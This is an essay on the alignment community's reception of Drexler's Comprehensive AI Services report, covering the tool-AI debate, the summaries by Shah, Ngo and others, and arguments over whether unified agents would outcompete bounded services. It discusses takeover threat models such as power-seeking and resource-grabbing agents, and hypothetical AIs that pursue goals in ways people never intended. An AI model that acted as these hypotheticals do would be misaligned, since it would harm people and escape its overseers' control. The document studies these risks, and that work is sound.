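# How alignment researchers received Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services report

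## What did the 2019 report claim, and which debate did it enter?

In January 2019, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler's technical report on the form that very powerful AI might take. Earlier writers on the dangers of advanced AI had mostly assumed a single machine with its own goals. Drexler instead proposed a growing collection of AI systems, each doing a particular job on request, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have disagreed about the proposal ever since.

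Drexler is an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, but in 1988 he also co-wrote a set of papers on computing organised as a market. The report's forty sections grew out of Google Docs that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. In the preface he says he made only "a modest effort to harmonize terminology" across them. The same argument therefore appears several times in slightly different words, and readers can find both a forecast and a safety proposal in the report.

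### The agent in the older picture

The scenario Drexler opposes goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the version Drexler attacks, the machine improves itself, gains general abilities and ends up with enormous power relative to the rest of the world. It is a unified agent, a single AI system that plans and acts across all domains in pursuit of its own lasting goals. Drexler usually calls this an "AGI agent", short for artificial general intelligence agent.

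Bostrom combines two ideas to explain why such a machine would seek power. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence means that many different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever the machine's goal, it will achieve more of it by staying in existence, becoming smarter and acquiring resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute and an early writer on the problem, has a well-known illustration, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips does not hate anyone, but people are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, and leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

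Drexler accepted that any level of intelligence can serve any goal, and he used this to limit the claim that intelligent systems will try to survive and accumulate resources. An intelligent system can serve a small goal, such as translating a page and then stopping. The drive to survive and accumulate comes from final goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future. A system whose task has an end has no such reason, however intelligent it is. Drexler also suspected that researchers pictured AI as an agent out of habit. The theory of rational, goal-directed agents began as an idealised model of human decision-makers, and he thought that researchers had removed the human psychology but left a "mind-shaped slot" for the AI to fill.

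### From research and development to general services

Drexler's own starting point is the research and development that produces AI. People devise training algorithms, build benchmarks, search for better network designs and lay out chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If advances in AI allow the gradual automation of all human tasks, then AI will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks. Anyone who expects human-level AI already accepts the premise, and Drexler thought the conclusion relatively uncontroversial.

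This is R&D automation, and in 2019 Drexler could point to early cases. Researchers had used machine learning to find better network architectures, training settings and rules for adjusting a network's weights. People still had to define what these searches covered, and Drexler expected that to remain true for some time. But as machines do more of the work, each improvement speeds up the next. Improvement becomes recursive because the whole stock of tools improves, without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler saw no obvious limit to the pace, and he warned that familiar harms such as criminal use and economic disruption could arrive sooner than people expect.

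What all this development produces is services. Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, and the client may be a person or another program. The feature that carries most of the safety argument is that a service delivers bounded results, using bounded resources in bounded time. (He describes these bounds as typical of services and leaves them out of his formal definition, which matters later, when he has to deal with services that lack them.)

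Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system would do better if it knew a great deal, such as chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, or history and human psychology to translate a novel. Its knowledge of the world could conceivably grow to a superhuman level. It would still only turn text in one language into text in another, and strong pressure to translate well and efficiently would focus its computation on that task. Drexler sees little to gain from modelling it as an agent with goals for the future.

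The translator also doesn't have to keep learning while it works. A separate development process can train it on text from everywhere, test it and release it as a fixed piece of software, then do the same for the next version. Drexler thought the word "intelligence" obscured this separation. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who couldn't form new memories because of a drug could still solve those problems. Engineers routinely separate the two abilities in AI development, although they come together in people.

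There is a more formal argument for the unified agent, and Drexler had to meet it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns a chooser whose preferences satisfy certain conditions of consistency. Such a chooser acts as if it had a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome *o* a number, and picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

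Drexler argues that sufficiently competent AIs, alone or in groups, need not behave like one agent maximising one such function. The theorem's conditions are very easy to satisfy. A system that acts only once cannot contradict itself, and neither can one that values all outcomes equally. The translator meets the conditions without having any goal beyond the text it is translating. There is also no standard way to add up utilities across agents, and a client may want the systems in a group to oppose each other, with one proposing a plan and another attacking it. Drexler seems right that the theorem does not force a collection of services to become a single agent, but it does not cover whether engineers or training processes might produce one anyway.

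Drexler gets generality from a service that develops new services. A single translator, or even a fixed catalogue of ten thousand services, would not be general intelligence, because someone could always want another service. If a client needed translation from a language that no existing system handles, development services would interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test the new translator, and monitor it in use. No system in the chain needs to be able to do everything, but the collection can extend itself to whatever anyone asks for. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 London talk with the same name as the report, Drexler said that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", plays the role of the G in AGI, for "general".

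Drexler considers two reasons to think that somebody will build a unified agent: self-improving AI might turn into one almost unavoidably, or agents might be so valuable that developers could not resist building them. He rejects the first because he thinks R&D can be automated, and recursively improved, without an agent. He rejects the second because he thinks a service that develops new services already supplies whatever an agent would. He also argues that in the usual catastrophe story, a system becomes good at building AI before it becomes good at outwitting everyone. Its developers would therefore have the AI-building ability first, and could use it for ordinary, inspectable development. Sealing that ability inside one opaque machine would be harder, riskier and no more useful, and developers would lose the ability to test components separately or have independent systems check one another.

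Part of this rests on a definition. Drexler writes that the C in CAIS ("comprehensive") is intended to be equivalent to the G in AGI ("general"), so anyone who thinks an agent could provide a service that CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example as infeasible. A comprehensive set of services can, by definition, do whatever an agent can do. But it might do some of those things more slowly, at greater cost or less well, which would give people a reason to build the agent.

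### A forecast and a piece of advice

In Section 4, Drexler presents his account as both a prediction of how AI will develop and a recommendation about how to build it. He argues that AI already advances through increasingly automated research and yields products that perform particular tasks, and that this pattern can continue up to superhuman ability. He recommends that developers keep to the pattern deliberately, because it makes room for competing systems and critics and avoids the classic risks of a self-modifying agent. He calls it fortunate that the prediction and the recommendation agree, since people are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that fits the direction AI development is already taking than one that opposes it.

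The report's forecast and its advice can fail separately. If companies turn out to prefer unified agents, the forecast is wrong, but the advice might still be good, although it would lose its main selling point, that developers give up nothing by following it. The forecast could also be right and the services still be dangerous. Drexler does not always keep the forecast and the advice apart. He writes in several places that advanced services "will (or readily could)" come before advanced agents. "Will" is a forecast, but "readily could" describes an option that somebody has to choose, possibly while competitors choose otherwise. Much of the later disagreement is about this difference.

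The report is also less reassuring than its central claim might suggest. Drexler accepts that agents are possible, though he denies that they are necessary, and many of his services are agents of a limited kind. A self-driving car, for example, has to plan and act. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can build anything can also build a dangerous unified agent, and CAIS would make that easier. He thinks people will probably build one unless somebody actively prevents it, because many want to realise the old dream of AGI. His claim about weak incentives is only that military and economic competition do not in themselves give people a reason to build such agents, though curiosity and ambition still might. He hopes that powerful services will exist by then and help to contain whatever people build, and he argues for this in later sections on collusion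 among AI systems and on the defences of a well-prepared world.

Other risks can arise without a unified agent. Section 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", covers malicious users, disruption of jobs and privacy, military threats, and seductive products that harm the people who welcome them. Interactions between services might also produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler singles out as particularly difficult the case where a person deliberately builds a highly adaptive system with an open-ended goal, such as making money. That system has a client, so it counts as a service under his formal definition, but it has none of the bounds that made the translator look safe.

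### The tool AI exchange of 2012

Alignment researchers had already debated a similar idea. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the passage. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the user decide whether to take it. He described tools and agents as short programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a human reader. Karnofsky argued that nearly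 all existing software could run as a tool, so the default expectation should be a general AI that also runs as a tool, which would be far safer.

The institute took the point seriously. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, quotes its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceding after he read a draft that the institute had not dealt with the tool argument in clear writing. (The idea itself was about a year older; Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which later made the best-known case against it, traces it to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn.)

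Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a tool sounded simple only when described in English. He did not claim that it was impossible or the wrong choice. Karnofsky's sketch of a program ran through every possible action, which no real planner can do; even Google Maps does not check every route. Karnofsky also assumed that the machine could work out what the user wanted, predict the consequences of each action and explain its choice. Explaining the choice is harder than it looks. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as promised. And once designers tell the machine to produce plans that people understand, it is optimising over what people believe. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine accurately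 reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

He also disputed that software mostly makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars apply stability control, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Users notice the small part of software that interacts with them. In the rest, human advice usually costs too much or adds too little.

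CAIS resembles tool AI closely enough that anyone who had followed this exchange could easily take it for the same idea under a new name. Drexler and Karnofsky both took ordinary software as the guide to advanced AI, and both denied that self-improvement leads to agents. But Karnofsky distinguished advising from acting, whereas Drexler distinguished bounded tasks from open-ended goals. Stability control acts without permission, so it is a counterexample to Karnofsky's picture of software, but it qualifies as a service in Drexler's sense.

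Yudkowsky's other complaint carries over better. "Translate this well and cheaply" is also just English, and somebody has to turn it into a training objective without unpleasant surprises. Drexler had at least a partial answer for advice. He proposed that designers optimise a plan for its results assuming the client adopts it, and give the system no credit for persuading the client. He added that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

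## Who summarised and endorsed the report, and what exactly did they endorse?

Some alignment researchers had debated Drexler's proposal for two years before they could cite it. In the preface, Drexler calls the Google Docs behind the report "widely-read". Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, remembered a draft that circulated semi-privately and had the impression that Drexler did not want people to know it existed. They could both be right if the documents were widely read within a small group. Dai wrote three posts partly in reply to the draft but did not cite it, so outsiders could not see what he was replying to.

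Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing future suffering, wrote a summary in 2017 but did not post it until 21 May 2020, with a warning that it might not match the final version of the report. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (Baumann, 2020) picks out three key ideas: general AI need not resemble an agent, the usual concept of intelligence is misguided, and people might keep control of high-level strategic decisions. None of the three is about automating AI research, which the published report opens with. Baumann thought the ideas had "some merit" and liked that Drexler questioned key assumptions. He was less sure of the details, and he thought people should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's texts often implied.

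Drexler took the argument to a wider audience in his 2018 London talk. He traced his interest back to discussions of AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write up his ideas, and he had only just done so. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, talked to Drexler some time before the report came out. In the blog's *Book Review* (2019), Alexander recalled that Drexler described the reception so far as mixed.

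### Why people read Shah instead

On 8 January 2019 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had read earlier drafts of the report and discussed them with Drexler, posted a summary of it on LessWrong. Many people probably learned about CAIS from Shah's post, which was a few pages long, while the report ran to about 210. One commenter thanked him on behalf of everyone who was never going to read 200 pages. Shah later said he had read the report three or four times before writing the summary because he had a lot of trouble understanding it.

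Drexler tried to make the report easy to skim by writing most section titles as full sentences and editing the table of contents to read as an overview. But he assumed readers knew the deep learning jargon and AGI worries of 2016 to 2018. Alexander complained that the report's claims "start sounding the same after a while". Even *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by an admirer who has followed Drexler's writing for more than a decade, calls that writing "tricky or frustrating". The essay advises readers to work the ideas out for themselves instead of relying on simplified translations.

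Shah concentrated on the early chapters because he believed, from his conversations with Drexler, that they contained the core of the model and that the later ones mostly answered particular objections. His post follows the main argument from automated research to services, and then to a service that creates other services. He put his own opinions in brackets to separate them from Drexler's. He gave little space to the later chapters, including some that other readers found striking. One commenter pointed to Section 40, where Drexler estimates that existing supercomputers have more raw processing power than a human brain, and said that the estimate scared him.

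Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, posted his own account of the report, *Comments on CAIS* (2019), on 12 January. He had read most of the report and had talked with Drexler several times over the preceding months. He wrote the post before reading Shah's summary, though he broadly agreed with most of what Shah said. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, followed on 30 January with *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019). Alexander's review came in August and drew 254 comments.

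Ngo and McCluskey both looked to Drexler's earlier career for an explanation. Drexler first described nanotechnology in terms of machines that copy themselves. As McCluskey tells it, worries about "grey goo" (runaway self-copying machines) led Drexler to recommend nanofactories. No single machine in a nanofactory can copy itself, but people can still use the factories to build better ones. CAIS similarly takes the "self" out of recursive self-improvement. McCluskey took this parallel as a sign that people on all sides were drawing on considerations that were only marginally relevant, and he did not think it settled who was right.

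### Where the summaries and the report differ

Alexander and Shah gave nearly opposite accounts of how AI research would proceed under CAIS. Alexander wrote that each research service would solve certain problems, but that human researchers would still have to apply the results and build something new. He added that someone could in theory automate every part of AI research, but that this would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. Shah wrote that basic AI research could keep improving without a human in the loop, and that an intelligence explosion could therefore still happen.

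Shah is closer to the report. In Section 1, titled "R&D automation provides the most direct path to an intelligence explosion", Drexler applies his argument about automation, in the limit, to every task in AI research. In Section 10 he describes automation that approaches completeness and amounts to recursive improvement. In Section 24 he expects continued technical and economic pressure towards potentially thorough automation, so he does not treat it as an eccentric project.

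Section 24 also has a distinction that neither summary conveys fully. Drexler separates three ways for people to be involved in research:

- **Participation** means acting inside the research loop, where a person may slow it down.
- **Guidance** means setting objectives and judging results.
- **Monitoring** means watching such things as information flows and the use of resources, so that somebody can intervene.

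Drexler calls human participation in the loop optional. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so they need not cause delay. This applies to basic technology, such as algorithms and training methods, but he expects many applications that act on the world to need extensive human involvement. Shah's phrase "without a human in the loop" is right about participation, but a hasty reader could take it to mean that no people are involved.

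Alexander's version has some basis in the text. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", and he says his model can accommodate human developers in any role. Alexander seems to have taken this early stage for the whole process, which makes CAIS sound slower and tamer than it is. Ngo, who revised his summary after Drexler commented on drafts, wrote that services could recursively improve AI technology and develop applications, "but usually with humans in the loop". That looks closer to Alexander's version than to Shah's, though Ngo's sentence covers both basic technology and applications, and it matches Section 24 well on applications.

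Alexander describes Drexler's view on whether anyone will build a unified agent more accurately than Shah does. Shah wrote in one sentence that CAIS suggests we will not have AGI agents. Drexler thinks people probably will build them unless somebody actively prevents it. Alexander reports this and adds that somebody will do it "if only for the lulz". Shah's post as a whole is less misleading than that one sentence, because he also explains how services could help to constrain an AGI.

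A smaller change in Shah's summary may matter more. He makes limits on results, resources and time part of the definition of a service, whereas Drexler only calls them typical and leaves them out of his formal definition. Under Shah's definition, the open-ended money-making system that worried Drexler is not a service. Someone who knows only Shah's version could conclude that services are safe by definition.

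Ngo also starts from bounded tasks but adds, as the report does, that services may or may not be agents. Alexander's description of services that "just sit around algorithmically mapping inputs to outputs" fits the translator but not the self-driving car.

The summaries also differ in how alarming they make the report sound. Alexander says Drexler recommends focusing on misuse and on the relatively mild ways in which services can fail. McCluskey quotes Drexler as saying that extreme risks may be relatively avoidable but could also arise sooner than expected. McCluskey also warns that CAIS is not a full solution. He says it lowers the risk that the first sufficiently powerful AGI conquers the world, and puts off the need for a permanent solution until people have more intelligence to work with. This seems a fair description of what Drexler was offering.

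Drexler responded to Shah's post by email, and Shah published edited extracts with Drexler's permission. The exchange was mostly about Shah's bracketed opinions. Drexler thought it was a mistake to believe that a unified agent would be inherently more flexible or efficient than services. In his view, an agent looks simpler only because people treat it as a black box and stop thinking about how it works. After the exchange, Shah separated two questions he had previously treated as one. The first was whether AI systems would be modular and transparent or opaque and tightly integrated. The second was whether an opaque, integrated system would pursue dangerous long-term goals. He disagreed with Drexler about the first and was not sure how much they disagreed about the second.

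### Four things to agree with

LessWrong's moderators added Shah's post to the site's curated list of posts they especially recommend. The person who announced this in a comment called the report one of the most interesting things written in AI alignment in the past year. He also disagreed with large parts of the report, while admitting that he was not working at the research level himself.

A lot of the praise was like this, so the word "endorsed" is too broad. Someone could accept any of four claims: that services will come before unified agents, that they will stay competitive once agents are possible, that they are safer, and that the model should guide safety research. Baumann's approval is too general to assign to any of these, but the other four readers were more specific.

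| Reader | Services come first | They stay competitive | They are safer | They should guide research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Yes | No, at most tasks | Partly; worries about systems that learn or plan while in use | Sees implications, sets no priorities |
| Ngo | Broadly, for replacing human workers | Doubtful | Yes, compared with unified superintelligences | Worth investigating, but not as the main focus |
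| McCluskey | Plausible, but a weak point | Unsure | Yes, though perhaps not safe enough | A good start that needs more rigour |
| Alexander | Undecided | Doubtful | Thinks they could help against hostile agents | No stated view |

Nobody in the table accepted the second claim, which Drexler needed to say that developers would give up nothing by following his advice.

Readers received the first claim much more favourably, but those who accepted it did not all mean the same thing. Shah thought services would arrive first because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. Ngo expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before there was a single superhuman AGI. He suggested that deep learning might keep succeeding wherever there is plenty of data without ever producing general reasoning. For example, a system could learn from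 court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, yet still not understand law as people do.

But Ngo also thought that the first *strongly* superhuman system would most likely be an agent with open-ended goals. Drexler's forecast was about superintelligent services, and imitation lawyers fall well short of that. Ngo therefore agreed with him about the early stages of AI and disagreed about the period that worried him most. (Dai doubted that services would have any significant head start at all.)

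Drexler's model relies on relatively responsible organisations developing CAIS well before anyone else can develop something equally powerful. McCluskey found this plausible but thought it one of the weakest parts of the analysis, and he used Section 40 of Drexler's report to explain why. That section compares the capacity of a machine with that of a human brain, using tasks that machines already perform at about human speed. If a task uses a fraction *m* of a machine that runs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the equivalent work uses a fraction *b* of a brain, the machine has *b*/*m* times the brain's capacity. Drexler put this ratio at about 10 or more across several tasks, though he called the estimates of *b* inherently uncertain. If he is right, the hardware for human-level AI may not be confined to a few large and cautious companies, and a poorly funded startup might be more willing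 to risk building an agent.

McCluskey gave CAIS a qualified endorsement on safety. He was around 50% confident that CAIS, together with a normal degree of vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. He considered the example of an AI told to cure cancer with no further human involvement, which might misjudge what people would accept and settle on uploading patients' minds or freezing their bodies. Under Drexler's approach, with a lot of help from AI, people would break the project into narrower goals and check each one. McCluskey guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours to months. He thought most people would accept the delay, but he found the example "close enough to be unsettling".

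McCluskey also wanted developers to agree on where narrow tasks end and broad goals begin, and to treat crossing that line as a warning. If companies have to give their systems broad goals to compete, then the risk is high and something is wrong with CAIS. This is one of the more useful ideas in the early reception, because it establishes in advance what would count against the model. It depends on drawing the line clearly. McCluskey was more hopeful than Drexler that this could be done, though he was dissatisfied with every description he had seen.

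Ngo agreed that a superintelligence made of services was significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one, but he saw this as a reason for technical researchers not to focus mainly on services. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers it by five percentage points, which is more than the four and a half gained by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. He therefore thought work on the more dangerous system was the better use of time, unless progress on the problems of services was much easier. He was less confident of this than of his other arguments. He still valued CAIS most for its research agenda of studying AI systems made of modular, bounded parts and asking when they would be safer or more dangerous than the alternatives.

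Alexander was the most hesitant. He saw that services might later help people deal with hostile superintelligences, if AI of the existing kind could be extended that far. But he suspected that somebody would eventually want the more effective agent, and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. He wondered how services would handle problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. He also asked whether developers might find agents easier to train than services, and whether an intelligent system can do without choosing for itself what to look at next. He didn't reach much of a conclusion either way.

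Alexander was more bothered that the report now struck him as common sense, yet he had thought of none of it when he read Bostrom's book in 2014. He asked his readers whether anyone had made the argument before. They pointed him to the tool AI debate and to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for an ecosystem of many AIs and who later reviewed the report himself. Alexander decided that the two together amounted to roughly Drexler's thesis in a less polished form. Drexler says in the preface that he made little effort to give proper scholarly credit, and that his more familiar ideas very likely had antecedents he did not cite.

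### Credit without agreement

Some commenters on Shah's post supported Drexler's advice for reasons he had not given. They wanted to use CAIS to change the course of AI development, whereas Drexler had recommended it partly because it required no such change. One noted the objection that a unified agent would eventually outperform services, but still thought CAIS worth promoting as a commercial template, because money and PhDs that go into bounded services do not go into unbounded agents. Another was excited because the model might shape policy and so delay AGI, but recalled that Drexler, when they last spoke, had seemed to think he was describing what would happen anyway.

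LessWrong users later reassessed how well the post had held up. One wrote that Drexler had put into concrete form intuitions that many people already used when thinking about AGI. This reviewer did not think those intuitions modelled AGI very well, but said the framing had still moved the discussion forward a good bit, and was particularly grateful for the long argument between Dai and Shah in the comments. Another found CAIS very different from how they naturally pictured advanced AI, and valued it for breaking old habits of thought. Someone could agree with either reviewer while rejecting all four claims in the table.

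People went on confusing interest in CAIS with agreement. Alexander later described Ngo's position as similar to Drexler's, and Ngo corrected him. The *Eric Drexler* page of a wiki about Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, reproduces the correction. Ngo wrote that Drexler focuses mainly on modularity, which Drexler claims leads to composite systems that are not dangerously agentic. Ngo himself expected unified AGIs that were not modular at all.

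## Would a single agent outperform a collection of services?

The early readers mainly doubted whether services could stay competitive once someone could build a unified agent. Shah and Ngo both expected a unified system to do most jobs better in the end. If they are right, a company that follows Drexler's advice will eventually lose business to one that doesn't.

### The record of end-to-end training

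Shah's objection came from the recent history of machine learning. Engineers can build a self-driving car from separate parts, with one part finding objects in the camera image, another predicting where they will move, and another steering. Or they can use end-to-end training, which trains one network on the whole task, from camera image to steering, and adjusts everything at once. In the first design, a part that passes on only a list of objects discards the rest of the image, including details that the steering might have needed. A network trained on the whole task can learn which of those details to keep.

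His argument has three premises:

1. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training has beaten structured systems wherever developers could use it, and in 2019 the same seemed to be happening in robotics.
2. The pattern will continue as tasks get broader.
3. Developers will eventually have enough computing power, data and model capacity to train one system on very broad tasks.

Shah concluded that a unified agent would outperform services at most tasks once somebody could build one. He expected integrated systems to replace structured ones gradually, task by task.

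Drexler had heard this argument from so many people, including Shah, that he answered it in the report. He didn't dispute the history, and in Section 17 he called the advances from end-to-end training startling. He also granted that if the method scaled to extremely broad abilities, at a good price and quality, advanced AI might have no separate parts for people to identify and test. But he disputed the second premise. He asked what end-to-end training would mean for a system that holds conversations, drives and does AI research. Somebody would have to find inputs, an architecture, outputs and an objective that trained it well on all of these. Researchers were then struggling to get networks to transfer what they had learned between similar games, so he saw no reason to expect a benefit from learning radically different tasks together.

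He also thought that separate parts could learn things that training on a single task would miss. For example, children chasing balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a car that has learned only from roads may handle them badly. A separate model of human behaviour could learn about them from playgrounds and help the car.

The playground example is a good argument for broad training data but a weaker one for separate parts, because one large network could learn from both roads and playgrounds. The point about transfer relied on 2017 methods, and foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) have since provided much better evidence than games could.

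Drexler's other reply was about complexity. Section 13 explains his remark to Shah that an agent looks simpler only because its mechanism is hidden. Any system that can improve AI has to do the work of AI research, and any system that can do every job needs all the abilities those jobs require, plus some way to coordinate them. A single agent would still need all of this, and everything would also have to fit inside one autonomous system whose goals motivate all useful tasks and no others. Drexler found it hard to see what anyone would gain from combining everything this way.

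In Section 26, Drexler sketches a service for designing machines. One part talks to the client, another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification, and a third generates designs and tests them in simulation. An agent that had learned engineering would have to do the same things, but nobody could see it doing them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an agent is simpler because its description is shorter, but Shah was talking about performance. A network can be extremely complicated inside and still be easier to produce than a structured system, because training replaces work that engineers would otherwise do by hand.

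### Integrated systems without long-term goals

The record of end-to-end training bears on whether AI systems will be modular or opaque, which is only the first of the two questions that Shah separated after his emails with Drexler. It leaves open whether an opaque system would have dangerous long-term goals. An opaque translation system, for example, could still translate one page and stop. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks, and so would not search widely for long-term plans. He also pointed out that existing training methods optimise over a limited period, and that nobody knew quite how to use them to build a system with longer-term goals. He still worried about inner optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach an objective, perhaps one their developers never intended.

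Drexler could therefore be wrong about modularity and still be right about much of the rest. An opaque network that does one bounded task counts as a service under his model, and he says in Section 17 that the model is compatible with end-to-end training. Without modularity, some safety measures would be unavailable, such as testing each component separately. The larger threat to his forecast is that tasks could keep getting wider until one system covers nearly everything.

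### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo thought this widening was likely. His main objection in *Comments on CAIS* is a dilemma with two premises:

1. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure that it is safe by itself.
2. The less powerful each service is, the harder it is to combine the services into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He took this to mean that developers would have to give up either safety or competitiveness. That doesn't quite follow, because both premises could be true and still leave a workable range in the middle. Drexler would also reject the first premise as it stands. He told Shah that people habitually saw flexible optimisation as the problem, when optimising a system for a bounded task usually constrains what it does. Shah's summary compares this to designing vehicles. Designers who optimise for speed get a racing car and those who optimise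 for passengers get a bus, but neither vehicle is good at everything.

Most of Ngo's detailed arguments support the second premise. His first example of a task he thought couldn't be divided was writing the post itself. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge, and kept changing. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how a service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

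Ngo allowed that advanced AI could have modules, but he argued that developers would be at a serious disadvantage if they insisted that people specify each module's role and its connections to the others, or even understand them. In his view, people aren't clever enough to know which internal structures are best, so systems that learn their own structure will outperform the alternatives. Drexler's argument requires each service to do a specific, known task. Otherwise, Ngo wrote, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

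Drexler argues in Section 38 that broad abilities nearly always come from a division of labour. Companies employ separate chemists and accountants because the two bodies of knowledge overlap very little, and merging their daily work would gain nothing. He also describes a neural translation system in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. These networks started out alike but specialised on their own during training in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning.

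Drexler presents this as evidence that specialisation helps even within a task that looks indivisible. It does support that, but it also supports Ngo, because no engineer decided what each small network would do, and the resulting specialities were not ones a person would have thought to assign. The system divided its labour, but not into the known, separately testable tasks that Drexler's safety argument relies on. McCluskey had a similar worry about connections between services. He wrote on Bayesian Investor that transparent protocols help human developers work faster, but that it might be faster still to let AI systems generate less transparent ones.

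Ngo next pointed out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services turn out to need the same abilities, combining those abilities in one system would probably be more efficient. A system that could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, since nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo thought that developers would then have built the kind of AGI that safety researchers were already worried about.

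Drexler can reply that services may share a component without merging. A robot nurse, for instance, could use the model of human behaviour from the car example. Sharing works for fairly specific abilities, but it gets harder if the component every service needs is general reasoning. Dai gave Shah the example of a service that judges how disruptive a new technology would be. There are few past examples to learn from, and a narrow system could easily miss whatever was new about the case. If developers used a general-purpose reasoner instead, it could also replace many of the narrow services, and the world would have moved past CAIS. Shah replied that he didn't have a detailed enough picture to say how such services would work.

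Drexler's best material on learning quickly is in Section 16. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car is 1/*N* as much. But copies of a unified system could pool their experience in the same way, so this is an advantage over isolated learners, not over unified systems in general. Pooling also helps most with tasks that many machines repeat. Ngo's quick learner would be most useful for unusual tasks that come up once, because there is no fleet to learn from.

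Somebody or something also has to combine the services. Drexler's proposal in Section 39 is to represent every task and every service as a list of numbers, or vector, and to train these representations so that a service lies close to the tasks it does well. A common measure of closeness between a task *t* and a service *s* is

cos(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|),

which is near 1 for a good match and usually near 0 for unrelated items. A request goes to the nearest service. If nothing is near enough, it goes to a service that develops new ones. Drexler notes that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already used this kind of search to match customers with products among billions of items.

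This is a plausible way to find a service for a task that has already been described, but it doesn't turn a vague aim into a series of tasks, which was Ngo's worry. He thought that a system able to combine modules for arbitrary purposes would need superhuman planning, broad knowledge of the world and as much time as a complicated plan might take. He guessed that Drexler would build this overseer out of bounded services too, and Shah confirmed that he would argue for this himself. The question would then be how well the divided overseer could compete, which depends on whether such tasks can be divided at all. Shah agreed with Ngo that this was the crux.

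Ngo's remaining argument was an analogy with evolution. Humans, the only known example of general intelligence, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Shah preferred to extrapolate from how earlier technologies had developed. Ngo answered that no past technology had looked like a distributed system capable of every human task either. A commenter argued that the result of a search depends on what it selects for, which may be the most useful point. Evolution selected organisms that reproduced, while AI researchers select programs that make money or impress other researchers. If those programs are mostly services, the analogy gives little reason to expect agents.

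### Branwen's argument that tools become agents

Branwen wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016, before the report came out, about AI that only gives people information. Half of his case is economic and starts from Amdahl's law. Under this law, if a human step takes a fraction *h* of a process's original time, speeding up everything else can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. In Branwen's example, a human overseer causes half of the delay in a trading system, so better software can at most double the system's speed. This limit would be a crippling disadvantage against a rival with no overseer.

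His second economic premise is that human checking eventually does more harm than good. In advanced chess, people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human errors increasingly decided games, even errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings. He allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change elsewhere, but he expected the pressure to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book on AI risk, later made the same commercial point, saying that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

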